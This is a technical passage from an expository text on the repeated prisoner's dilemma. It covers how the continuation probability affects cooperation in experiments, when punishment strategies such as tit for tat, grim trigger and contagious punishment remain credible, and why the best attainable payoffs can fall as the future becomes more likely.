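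A simplified version of their game, played in rounds at δ = 0.9, illustrates how much doubt a larger group adds. With their baseline payoffs (18, 14, 10, 6), cooperating earns 4 points less than defecting in a given round, whatever the others do. If everyone either always defects or uses grim trigger (cooperating until someone defects), opening with cooperation is worthwhile only if all the others do the same. It then earns 4 extra points in each of nine expected later rounds, so the probability that all the others cooperate must be at least 1/9 to make up for the 4 points lost in the first round.

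| Group size | Chance that each of the others must have of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 9 | 76% |

In the experiment, people could change their choice at any moment, and matches lasted a minute on average. Cooperation fell as groups grew, which Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute to this kind of uncertainty. The effect was weaker with two other sets of payoffs under which people cooperated less anyway. Participants cooperated much less when they could choose intermediate levels of cooperation, although one might have expected small first steps to build trust. The expected length of a match was always the same, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of raising δ. The results do suggest that a δ well above the threshold may not be enough to sustain cooperation in a large group.

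### Playing against a known strategy

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about what the other player would do. Their participants played against a computer program that they knew used grim trigger, and the screen showed the program's next move before every choice. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, the best plan was to cooperate in every round when the continuation probability δ was above the threshold of 0.5 and to defect in every round when it was below.

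Each participant played 24 matches across six continuation probabilities (δ). These ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 for a group of 100 students and a group of 149 online workers, and from 0.1 to 0.85 for another group of 101 students.

| | Students | Online workers | Students, higher δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the best plan in every round | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Followed it in about 95 percent of rounds or more | 5% | 3% | 8% |
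| Cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Cooperated in the first round at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |

Almost everyone responded to δ, but almost nobody in the way the theory prescribes. Cooperation rose gradually instead of jumping at 0.5. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the first two groups opened with cooperation, although defecting had the higher expected payoff. This may be partly because a mistake that close to the threshold lowers the expected payoff only slightly. But about a quarter of people still opened with defection at δ = 0.7, where the expected loss was large.

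Even so, the students in the first group responded to δ more strongly than people with human partners seem to. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the survey's estimates that cooperation between experienced humans would rise from 16 percent at δ = 0.1 to 63 percent at δ = 0.7, while among these students it rose from 10 to 76 percent. Doubt about the partner therefore explains part, but not all, of the shortfall in ordinary experiments.

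Two mistakes were common after the first round. More than half of the participants in each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same match, which can only lose points because the program never cooperates again after a defection. Many cooperated at first and defected later, apparently trying to catch the last round, which Duffy and colleagues call end-timing. This is a mistake because, at a constant δ, the match is equally likely to continue after every round. With practice, the first mistake became rarer and end-timing became more common. Both were more frequent at higher values of δ, where matches last longer and there are more chances to err.

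In experiments with two human players, some people who defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation may do so because they guess that the match is about to end. Researchers may mistake these defections for distrust or error.

### Whether cooperation ever falls as δ rises

In both Dal Bó's experiment and the 2011 experiment, cooperation among experienced players rose with δ for every set of payoffs. Reversals, where cooperation falls as δ rises, do occur elsewhere.

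In the first match of the 2011 experiment, cooperation fell as δ rose, much as it did in Murnighan and Roth's 1983 experiment. When δ rose from 1/2 to 3/4, cooperation over all rounds fell from 28 to 22 percent at R = 32 and from 40 to 26 percent at R = 40. At R = 32, 34 percent of people opened with cooperation at both values of δ, so the whole difference came from later rounds. After people had played many matches, the pattern had reversed. The early drop looks like the behaviour of people who do not yet know what δ implies, and the 1983 participants, who met each setting once, were in the same position.

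People also seem to choose always defect less often when continuation is more likely. In the survey's data for the payoffs with R = 32, the share who chose it when asked to specify a strategy in advance was 53 percent at δ = 0.5, 47 percent at 0.75, 14 percent at 0.9 and 22 percent at 0.95. Only 36 participants played at 0.95, too few to read much into the increase from 14 to 22 percent.

Fréchette and Yuksel separated δ, the weight on later payoffs, from the expected length of the game. With δ held fixed, people defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected longer interactions. In experiments with random stopping, a higher continuation probability raises both δ and the expected length, so they measure only the combined effect. In the usual range, the effect of δ seems to be larger.

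The evidence is also sparse. The survey covers papers published before 2014 and the two researchers' own work, and its data contain only seven values of δ: 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.8, 0.875, 0.9 and 0.95. Fourteen of the 32 combinations of payoffs and δ are at 0.75, and no set of payoffs appears at more than four values. Pooling does not solve this, because the survey's regressions fit a single slope for δ and would not show a dip.

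Duffy and colleagues tested the finest grid of δ values, with nine between 0.1 and 0.85 for one set of payoffs. First-round cooperation in their higher-δ group rose almost without interruption as δ increased and levelled off near the top. But participants played against a program that always used grim trigger and, unlike human partners, could not change its strategy when δ changed.

The survey could therefore have missed a reversal over a narrow range of δ. The strategy with three rounds of compensation, described earlier, deters defection only when δ is between about 0.44 and 0.72, and the survey's data include only one value in that range.

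## When punishing a defector must itself pay

A strategy can also stop working at a high δ because punishing a defector usually means giving up some cooperation, which is worth more when more rounds are likely to follow. A player who has been cheated may then do better to overlook the defection, and a partner who expects this has no reason to fear retaliation.

The earlier thresholds were derived by assuming that players retaliate against defection. Subgame perfection also requires that retaliating be worthwhile for the player who does it, and for some strategies this sets an upper limit on δ.

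### Tit for tat after one defection

Suppose Ann and Bob both use tit for tat in the donation game, and in the previous round Bob defected while Ann cooperated. Ann now defects and Bob cooperates, and they swap roles in every round after that. Ann therefore receives b, −c, b, −c and so on, and her expected total is (b − δc)/(1−δ²).

Ann could overlook the defection and cooperate. Bob cooperates in this round anyway, since he is copying her last move, so both would cooperate from now on and her total would be (b−c)/(1−δ). Punishing is at least as good if

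b − δc ≥ (1+δ)(b−c),

which simplifies to δ ≤ c/b.

Bob also has to accept the punishment. If he cooperates while Ann defects, he receives −c, b, −c, b and so on, for a total of (δb − c)/(1−δ²). If he defects instead, both players keep copying each other's defections and he gets 0. So he accepts the punishment only if δ ≥ c/b.

Both conditions hold only at δ = c/b. The table shows the totals for b = 3 and c = 1, where c/b is 1/3.

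| δ | Ann punishes | Ann overlooks it | Bob accepts | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.93 | 2.67 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.05 | 20 | 8.95 | 0 |

Against a tit-for-tat partner, each act of cooperation costs c now and brings b in the next round, whatever happened before. If δb is greater than c, cooperating is the better choice in every round, including the one in which Ann is supposed to retaliate against Bob. So the same condition that keeps Bob from defecting also makes Ann unwilling to punish him if he does.

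Kalai and colleagues found the condition for general payoffs. Suppose Ann has just cooperated. Bob will cooperate next and then copy her, whether his own last move was C or D. Ann's rule, however, depends on his last move. She cooperates forever after C, and alternates between T and S after D. If both responses are best replies to the same behaviour by Bob, they must be worth the same to her, so

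(1+δ)R = T + δS.

If Ann has just defected, the same reasoning gives

(1+δ)P = S + δT.

Adding the two equations gives T + S = R + P, which is the special property of the donation game. Subtracting them then gives δ = (T−R)/(T−P). With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, tit for tat is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, T + S is 5 and R + P is 4, so tit for tat is not subgame perfect at any δ. If the two players have different values of δ, each player's payoffs must match that player's own δ.

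Kalai and colleagues call this equilibrium accidental, and they prove that the problem extends to every deterministic strategy that responds only to the other player's past moves, however many it takes into account. Suppose Bob uses such a strategy and Ann uses any strategy. If the pair is subgame perfect at every δ in some interval, however short, both players must defect in every round.

The proof compares two histories in which Ann made the same moves and Bob made different ones. Bob's strategy ignores his own moves, so he behaves the same way after both, and Ann must get the same total payoff after either history. Each total is a sum of her payoffs weighted by powers of δ. Two such sums can be equal at a single δ by coincidence, but if they are equal throughout an interval, Ann's payoffs must be the same round by round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each pair of moves gives a player a different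 payoff, so play must continue identically after the two histories. Bob's past moves therefore never affect what happens next, and he has no reason to cooperate.

### Punishments that do not start a feud

Under tit for tat, Bob answers Ann's retaliation with his own, so by punishing him she loses a partner who would otherwise have cooperated. Under the version of grim trigger in which a player's own defection also triggers permanent defection, she has already lost that partner. After any defection, each player expects the other to defect in every later round, so cooperating alone would earn −c instead of 0 and would not change the other's later moves. Punishing is therefore better at any δ, and grim trigger has a lower limit on δ of c/b but no upper limit.

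Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit on the continuation probability either. After Bob's defection, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. If Ann cooperated in that round instead, she would get −c and delay the return by a round.

Contrite tit for tat punishes as moderately as tit for tat but tracks who is at fault. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes the rules. Each player has either good or bad standing. Cooperating always gives a player good standing. Defecting gives a player bad standing, unless that player had good standing and the other did not. A contrite tit-for-tat player defects only in that case.

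If Bob defects by mistake, he loses his standing. In the next round he cooperates while Ann defects, and then both are in good standing and cooperate again. Ann gains by punishing, because she gets b instead of b − c in that round and Bob will cooperate afterwards whatever she does. If Bob refuses the punishment and defects again, he saves c now but stays in bad standing and loses b in the next round. He therefore accepts if δ ≥ c/b, which is also the condition for not defecting in the first place.

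For general payoffs, contrite tit for tat is subgame perfect when δ is at least the larger of (T−R)/(R−S) and (P−S)/(R−S). With Axelrod's payoffs, this threshold is 2/3, the same as tit for tat's Nash threshold, but contrite tit for tat's punishment is also credible at every higher δ.

Boerlijst and colleagues credit contrite tit for tat to Sugden, who showed in 1986 that it is evolutionarily stable if players occasionally make the wrong move. Such mistakes eventually produce every possible situation, so a strategy that prescribes a bad move in any of them loses ground to one that does not. Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated populations that began with always defect and in which one move in a thousand was a mistake. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they found that 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit for tat or close variants of it when T = 5.5, and 71 did when T = 3.5. The simulated game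 was infinitely repeated, so these results cannot show how the outcome depends on δ.

Generous tit for tat avoids the problem in another way. If it forgives a defection with probability q = 1 − c/(δb), the partner gets the same total payoff from any plan and is therefore willing to retaliate when the rule requires it. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies that give every opponent the same payoff equalizers. But only one q works for each δ above c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.6, generous tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium at every δ from 0.83 up but subgame perfect only at 0.83. At higher δ, a player facing it strictly prefers to cooperate in every round and would not carry out the punishment.

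### Punishing strangers

People who rarely meet the same person twice cannot punish a particular offender. A community can still deter defection through what game theorists call contagious punishment, in which anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting on everyone they meet. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that this can sustain cooperation even when people know only what happened in their own encounters.

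*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives exact conditions for a community of any size. The calculation is short for four people, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave. A random draw pairs them in each round, and nobody recognizes anyone. The payoffs are T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.05, so cheating a cooperator is only slightly better than mutual cooperation, and being cheated is only slightly worse than mutual defection.

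Suppose Bob defects on Ann in the first round. If there is a second round, Ann and Bob both defect in it. With probability 1/3 they are paired with each other, and Carol and Dave go on cooperating. With probability 2/3, Ann and Bob each meet one of the other two, and from then on all four defect. The expected number of cooperators Bob exploits from the second round on, X, therefore satisfies X = 2/3 + (δ/3)X, so X = 2/(3−δ). Counting Ann, his expected total is 1.1 × (1+δX) = 1.1 × (3+δ)/(3−δ). Cooperating throughout is worth 1/(1−δ), which is at least as much as defecting if δ is 0.21 or more.

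But Ann also has to be willing to pass the punishment on. Suppose she cooperates in the second round and defects from the third.

- **She meets Carol or Dave**, with probability 2/3. Cooperating costs her 0.1, and it keeps that person cooperative. In the next round, she meets the same person again with probability 1/3 and can get 1.1 by defecting.
- **She meets Bob**, with probability 1/3. Cooperating costs her 0.05 and has no effect on anyone, since Bob defects from now on anyway.

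Ann's expected cost from not punishing is 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.05, or 0.083. Her expected gain is δ × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1.1, or 0.244δ. She punishes only if the gain is no larger than the cost, which requires δ to be 0.34 or less. The scheme therefore works only for δ between about 0.21 and 0.34, when people expect to play between 1.3 and 1.5 rounds. If they expect to play longer, a cheated player prefers not to punish, because this slows the spread of defection.

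Ann is most tempted to do this because she is the first victim. If more people were already defecting, sparing one more would make less difference. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) proves this point, a step in Ellison's analysis of the same game.

The upper limit on δ is lower when the benefit of cooperation, b, is larger relative to its cost, c. In the donation game with four players, Ann punishes only if δ is at most 4.5 × c/b.

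| b (with c = 1) | Lowest δ that deters defection | Highest δ at which victims punish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | No limit |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

When b is ten times c, the community has the most to gain from cooperation, but this threat of punishment fails whenever people expect to play more than 1.8 rounds.

Camera and Gioffré show that the upper limit disappears in a community of N people if

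P − S ≥ (N−2)(R−P).

A cheated player is N − 2 times as likely to meet someone who still cooperates as to meet the person who cheated them. Cooperating with a player who still cooperates gives up T − R and preserves at most one later chance to exploit that player, which is worth T − P. Cooperating with the cheater gives up P − S and preserves nothing. If P − S is above the bound, the loss outweighs the gain at any δ. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, since for the four players above it is 2, but a P − S of 0.53 is already enough at every δ.

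In a community of 100, the bound is 98 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Pei calls the losses that Kandori's theorem requires in large populations implausibly large, and adds that a single defection is enough to end all cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes by defecting gains in the current round, because defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does. Pei also considers a game between sellers, who choose high or low effort, and buyers, who choose whether to trust them. A buyer gets 1 by trusting a high-effort seller, −1 by trusting a low-effort one, and 0 by not trusting. A buyer cheated in the first round has probably met the only dishonest seller, so she does best to trust the next one, and the contagion never starts. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz in which buyers punish only once they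 have reason to think that bad behaviour is already widespread.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Contrite tit for tat works only if both players agree on who is at fault. If Ann wrongly believes that Bob defected, she retaliates. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and they take turns defecting from then on. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that each player then averages (T+S)/2, which is 1 per round in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

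The players in Bhaskar and Obara's model can never settle such a disagreement, because each sees only a private and sometimes wrong signal of the other's move. Suppose they play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round to each player, and each signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the other signal.

Grim trigger fails at every δ if both players are certain to start with it. Suppose Ann's first signal is bad. She knows that Bob cooperated, because grim trigger opens with cooperation, so the signal must be wrong. With probability 0.99, Bob received a good signal and is about to cooperate again. Ann does better to ignore the signal, so nobody carries out the punishment.

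Bhaskar and Obara's players instead randomize at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection, which are equally attractive to them, so Ann is unsure which one Bob chose. With very rare errors, the probability of starting with grim trigger is (1−δ)/δ here, which equals tit for tat's invasion barrier. A bad first signal now probably means that Bob chose permanent defection, so Ann is right to defect.

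The difficulty comes when Ann gets a bad signal after a long run of good ones. Either she misread Bob's move in this round, or Bob misread hers in the previous round and has begun to punish her. Each explanation requires one error, so the two are about equally likely, and Ann's confidence that Bob is still cooperating falls to about one half. She defects only if that confidence is below the level at which cooperating becomes worthwhile, which is also (1−δ)/δ. For her to punish Bob, this level must therefore be more than 1/2, so δ must be below 2/3. Since the level cannot exceed 1, δ must also be above 1/2.

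The next table compares a δ inside this range with one above it, for the 1 percent error rate.

| | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Ann needs in order to cooperate | 70% | 13% |
| Her confidence after a bad first signal | 2% | 0.2% |
| Her confidence after many good signals and one bad one | 49% | 49% |
| What she does in the last case | Defects | Cooperates |

A single bad signal after a long run of cooperation is equally strong evidence of defection in both columns. At δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth too much for Ann to end it over a 50% chance that Bob defected. If Bob knows this, he can defect once after a few good rounds and expect Ann to overlook it.

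Even within the range, players earn less as δ rises. Both opening options give the same expected total, and permanent defection earns 2 once if the partner opened with grim trigger and 0 otherwise. When errors are very rare, the normalized payoff is therefore 2(1−δ)²/δ, which is close to 1 just above δ = 0.5 but only 0.53 at δ = 0.6 and 0.33 at δ = 2/3.

The upper limit on δ depends on how the players' errors are related, and punishment is more credible when they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time than when each errs alone. Suppose that when one player misreads a move, the other does too nine times out of ten. If Ann sees a bad signal, she then thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that Bob will cooperate, because he probably saw a bad signal too. Even if both players were certain to start with grim trigger, she punishes as long as (1−δ)/δ is at least 0.1, which puts the upper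 limit at about 0.91.

With more than two players, the problem of contagious punishment returns. *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Obara, 1999) notes that a player who suspects one defector may keep cooperating so that the others don't defect too. Obara avoids this by assuming that the probability of any combination of signals depends only on how many errors it contains. A player who gets a bad signal about one person then thinks it likely that others got bad signals too. Most of the group will probably be defecting by the next round, so continuing to cooperate would do little to prevent defection.

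### Making the future count for less

Contagious punishment and grim trigger with private signals can both work in a middle range of δ but fail above it. When δ is too high, players can restore either one by making a defection today affect less of the future.

The first uses public randomization. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) adds an amnesty to Kandori's scheme. After every round, all players see a random number, and if it is high enough, everyone returns to cooperation regardless of the past. The punishment then continues only if the game goes on and no amnesty occurs, so, as in the argument for restarts, the effective δ is the actual δ times the probability of no amnesty.

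For the four strangers at δ = 0.9, an amnesty probability between about 62 and 77 percent puts the effective δ between 0.21 and 0.34. More frequent amnesties lower the effective δ, which makes victims more willing to punish but also makes defecting more attractive, so the first effect sets the upper limit and the second sets the lower. Pei shows why the lower limit is always below the upper one. When a player who still expects universal cooperation is just indifferent about defecting, a player who has met a defector prefers to defect, because further defection does less damage once it has begun. Ellison's scheme therefore works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs once δ is high enough.

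For Bhaskar and Obara's players, restarting with probability 43 percent after each round lowers the effective δ from 0.9 to 0.51. The resulting normalized payoff is 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

The second method needs no shared signal. The players divide the game into n separate games and play them in rotation. With n = 5, two people who meet every weekday could treat Mondays as one game, Tuesdays as another, and so on. They would answer a defection on a Monday only on later Mondays. If δ is 0.9 from one weekday to the next, the chance of reaching the following Monday is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is inside the range from 0.5 to 2/3. In general, the effective continuation probability in each game is δⁿ.

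The table gives the values of δ at which each scheme works for different n. The first column of ranges is for the four strangers, and the second is for the players with private signals and very rare errors.

| n | Four strangers | Private signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.50–0.67 |
| 2 | 0.46–0.58 | 0.71–0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.79–0.87 |
| 4 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.84–0.90 |
| 5 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.87–0.92 |

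Because n must be a whole number, the ranges do not cover every δ. For the players with private signals, δ = 0.7 is too high for n = 1, while n = 2 lowers the effective δ to 0.49, which is too low. For the strangers, the ranges leave a gap from 0.34 to 0.46 and a tiny one just below 0.6. Above the last gap, the ranges overlap, so some n always works, though the payoff can depend on which n is used. At δ = 0.9, the players with private signals can use n = 4, 5 or 6, with normalized payoffs of 0.36, 0.57 and 0.83.

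Camera and Gioffré's *Beyond Grim* (2018) applies the same idea to strangers who answer a defection only in every nth round and cooperate in between. They find that the gaps close if the gain from defecting is small enough, and suggest that this restraint helps explain why people in experiments seldom punish forever. Their result shows that victims are sometimes willing to carry out only milder punishment. It explains actual behavior less well, since forgiving someone is different from punishing them at fixed intervals.

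### When some people always defect

Amnesties and rotation make contagious punishment credible, but the equilibria must also hold up when players break the rules. According to Pei, if everyone occasionally defects by accident, Ellison's equilibrium with amnesties keeps cooperation nearly complete as long as accidents are rare. Without amnesties, cooperation eventually breaks down, although the players' payoffs can still be close to those of full cooperation.

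In the second, harder case, a few people always defect, and an amnesty does not change their behaviour. A player who has met several defectors may conclude that the community is full of such people, and then has no reason to cooperate after the amnesty. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that a small fraction of people committed to fixed behaviour is enough to destroy contagious equilibria. They think this partly explains why participants in experiments do not behave as these equilibria predict.

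Some form of contagion can nevertheless be the best a community can do. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies large populations whose members see each other's behaviour imperfectly. It considers only equilibria in which two people who meet never settle for an outcome when another equilibrium of their encounter would be better for both. Among these, a version of contagion that tolerates some noise is optimal. Its payoffs fall faster than those of a fixed partnership as noise or the gain from defecting increases, so it is best suited to small stakes.

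### One strategy or all of them

With fixed rules, raising δ first makes contagious punishment among the four strangers an equilibrium and then stops it from being one, and the same is true of grim trigger with private signals. The set of all equilibria need not behave this way. With public randomization, players can restart the game often enough to keep any payoffs they could reach at a lower δ. Bhaskar and Obara use this to show that players can come close to full cooperation at any δ above grim trigger's threshold if errors are rare enough. With rotation alone, their result requires δ close to 1.

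Other strategies can also fill the gaps that rotation leaves. Bhaskar and Obara contrast their method with one developed by Piccione and by Ely and Välimäki, in which each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting and so has no need to work out what the other has seen. Generous tit for tat can do this in the donation game. If each signal is wrong with probability e, a player's cooperation raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by (1−2e)(1−q). The player is indifferent if

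δb(1−2e)(1−q) = c.

With b = 2, c = 1 and e = 0.01, the right q at δ = 0.7 is 0.27, which gives each player a normalized payoff of 0.99. Neither the original grim-trigger scheme nor its rotated version works at that δ. A suitable q exists at every δ above 0.51, so in this game a longer future does not rule out cooperation, even without a shared signal.

But the indifference holds only if q fits δ exactly. If δ is 0.75 instead of 0.7, the partner of a player with q = 0.27 strictly prefers to cooperate in every round, even when the partner's own rule calls for retaliation. Cavounidis and colleagues found this weakness in equilibria with private signals, and it is also why tit for tat is subgame perfect at only one δ.

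## When the best attainable payoff falls as continuation becomes more likely

When players share a random signal, any payoff they can attain remains attainable as δ rises, because they can use the signal to restart the game. Without a signal, a higher δ can make some payoffs unattainable, even in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma where both players see every move and punishment is credible. Mailath and colleagues found that the most one player can get in an efficient equilibrium falls for a while as δ rises, then jumps back up.

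The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, which is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 1/2. Below that, the only equilibrium is permanent defection.

### How much Ann can take

In an efficient equilibrium that gives Ann more than 1 per round, Bob cooperates in every round and Ann sometimes defects. Each defection raises Ann's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers Bob's from 1 to −1, so Bob loses two points for every point Ann gains. Bob can always get 0 by defecting, so Ann can get at most 3/2 per round, which leaves Bob with 0.

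Cooperating lowers Bob's payoff by 1 in every round, whatever Ann does. If he ever defects, both defect from then on and he gets 0 in every later round. So he cooperates only as long as he expects a total payoff of at least 1 from later rounds.

At δ = 1/2, Ann can get the full 3/2 by defecting in the first round and cooperating afterwards. Bob loses 1 in that round but expects one more round on average, worth 1 to him, so he is just willing to cooperate. Ann's expected total is 3, which normalizes to 3/2.

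At δ = 0.6 the same path leaves Bob with an expected total of 0.5. Ann would like to take that too, but she could do so only by defecting again. Defecting in round two would lower Bob's expected total by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than the 0.5 he has. Defecting in round five would lower it by only 0.26, so his total would stay positive. But cooperating in round four would lower Bob's payoff in that round by 1, and his later rounds would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to him, so he would defect then. The same problem arises with any defection by Ann after the first round. She can defect only in the first round, because Bob has not had to cooperate before it.

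Her normalized payoff is then 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises because one round's advantage counts for less in a longer game. Bob's payoff is 2δ − 1, which rises with δ.

Bob will accept a later defection if δ × (−1 + δ/(1−δ)) is at least 1, which simplifies to 2δ² ≥ 1. At δ = 1/√2, or about 0.7071, Ann can therefore defect in the first two rounds, and her payoff returns to 3/2.

| δ | Rounds in which Ann defects | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Sum |
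|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1/√2 (about 0.707) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1, 2, 6, 17, 22 and so on | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When δ is just below 1/√2, Ann's best payoff is 1.29, 14 percent less than at δ = 1/2. For every δ of at least 3/4, she can get 3/2.

### The irregular stretch

When δ is between 0.707 and 0.75, whether Ann can get exactly 3/2 depends on the precise value of δ, because some values of Bob's normalized payoff from a given round onward are unattainable. If both players cooperate in a round, his payoff from that round on must be at least 2 − 2δ, or he would have defected. If Ann defects, it can be at most 2δ − 1, which he gets if she never defects again. No efficient equilibrium of this kind can therefore leave Bob with a payoff between 2δ − 1 and 2 − 2δ. This gap runs from 0.2 to 0.8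 at δ = 0.6 and closes at δ = 3/4.

For Ann to get 3/2, Bob's payoff from round one on must be 0. The moves made so far then determine his payoff from each later round on, and the plan fails if that payoff ever lands in the gap. At δ = 0.6 the plan fails at once, because after Ann's first defection Bob's payoff from round two on must be 0.67, which is in the gap. At δ = 0.72 the gap runs from 0.44 to 0.56. After two defections by Ann, Bob's payoff from round three on must be 0.93. It falls with each round of cooperation, and by round nine it is 0.49, which is in the gap.

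At δ = 0.72, Ann does best by defecting in rounds one and two and then in every eighth round, starting with round ten, which gives her 1.497. The same schedule is best for every δ from about 0.718 to just below 0.721. It gives her exactly 3/2 at the lower end and slightly less as δ rises. At about 0.721 she can get back to 3/2 by switching to defecting only in rounds one, two and nine. Her best payoff goes through small falls and recoveries like this over the whole stretch, and it never drops below 1.49.

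Mailath and colleagues prove that the values of δ at which Ann falls short are "open and dense", which means that every interval in this stretch contains a smaller interval where she cannot get 3/2. There are still uncountably many values at which she can. Mailath and colleagues do not know how much of the stretch each set of values takes up, since an open and dense set can have a very small total length.

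When Ann gets less than 3/2, her best efficient schedule always ends in a repeating cycle, but it doesn't have to when she gets exactly 3/2. At δ = 3/4, for example, her defections never settle into a pattern. Berg and Kitti (2012) show in *Equilibrium Paths in Discounted Supergames* that, more generally, payoff sets without a shared signal behave like fractals.

The restriction to efficient equilibria matters because Ann can sometimes do better in an inefficient one. Just below δ = 0.721, the schedule with defections in rounds one, two and nine gives Bob a payoff slightly below 0. Letting him defect on Ann once in the distant future makes up the shortfall and barely reduces her payoff.

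These fine distinctions would not matter to people who know δ only roughly. Even at δ = 1/2 and 1/√2, Ann's best schedule leaves Bob exactly indifferent, so he would refuse if he thought δ was slightly lower.

### Favours come in whole rounds

The best attainable payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.29 because Ann cannot partly defect in a round. At δ = 0.6, one defection leaves Bob with more than he needs, and two leave him with too little.

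A shared random signal solves this. Suppose Ann defects in the first round, and the players then draw a number that both can see. With probability 5/12 she defects again in round two, and otherwise both cooperate. From round three on, both cooperate. Bob's total from round two on is 0.5 if she defects again and 2.5 if she does not, which averages 1.67. Multiplied by 0.6, this is exactly 1, so he is willing to cooperate in the first round. Ann's payoff is 3/2.

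The draw has to come after Bob's first cooperation. If he knew beforehand that Ann would defect twice, he would refuse. In general, the probability of a second defection that keeps Ann at 3/2 is

(2δ − 1)/(2δ(1−δ)).

This is 0 percent at δ = 1/2, 42 percent at 0.6, 95 percent at 0.7 and 100 percent at 1/√2, where she no longer needs the signal. Dividing the favour would work equally well. If Ann could give 7/12 of the usual help in round two at δ = 0.6, both players would have the same expected payoffs as with the draw.

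Ann can't replace the signal with a private coin toss. She gains 1 whenever she defects, so she would follow the coin only if defecting reduced her later payoff by the same amount. In an efficient equilibrium, each unit she gives up later gives Bob two. Mailath and colleagues calculate that for δ below 3/4, Bob would then have to receive more than 1 per round, which is impossible on the efficient schedules that favour Ann.

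Whether people have a shared signal depends on the setting. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that players who can talk to each other can create a joint lottery, but that antitrust law may forbid competing firms to communicate. People may also not use a signal they have, as happened in Dal Bó's experiment.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also distinguish whether any sequence of moves produces a given pair of payoffs from whether players would follow that sequence. Here such a sequence exists, but the players would not follow it. At δ = 0.6, Ann and Bob would get exactly 3/2 and 0 if Ann defected in rounds one, four and eight and at suitable intervals afterwards. However, Bob would not cooperate in round two, because he would expect only 0.67 from later rounds.

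### Earlier work and other payoffs

The effect was known in outline before Mailath and colleagues worked it out. Sorin's *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1986) uses payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, which are those of the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, plus one point in every cell. Below δ = 1/4, the only equilibrium payoff is 1 for each player. At exactly 1/4, he found that the players can reach every pair of payoffs between 1 and 4. One player can also get up to 4.75 if the other gets 1.

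Most of these equilibria depend on the coincidence that 1/4 is the only value of δ at which tit for tat is subgame perfect in this game. In Sorin's construction, each player cooperates in the first round with some probability, then plays tit for tat, copying the other's last move. At this value of δ, each player's payoff depends only on how likely the other is to cooperate in the first round, so neither has a reason to change their own probability.

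The 4.75 comes from a single defection followed by cooperation, as in Ann's case. Sorin remarks that the set of equilibrium payoffs does not grow steadily with δ, because only countably many efficient pairs remain between 1/4 and 1/2. He considered the full set quite difficult to compute at other values of δ. Mailath and colleagues later computed the best efficient payoff at those values, but not the whole set.

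*The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs* (Stahl, 1991) examines how the payoffs change with δ when a shared signal lets players correlate their moves. With Mailath and colleagues' payoffs, players with a signal can reach every feasible payoff pair that gives both at least 0 once δ reaches 1/2. According to Berg, players without a signal need δ to reach 3/4. With Axelrod's payoffs, the thresholds are 1/2 with a signal and 5/7 without one.

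The calculation for Ann and Bob applies to any donation game. Ann's best efficient payoff falls as δ rises from c/b, where cooperation becomes possible, toward √(c/b), where Bob first tolerates a second defection. Every efficient split is available once δ reaches (b+c)/(2b). The table uses c = 1.

| b | Cooperation possible from | Second defection possible from | Every efficient split from | Fall in Ann's best payoff |
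|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.50 to 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 2.67 to 2.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 3.75 to 3.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 9.90 to 9.68 |

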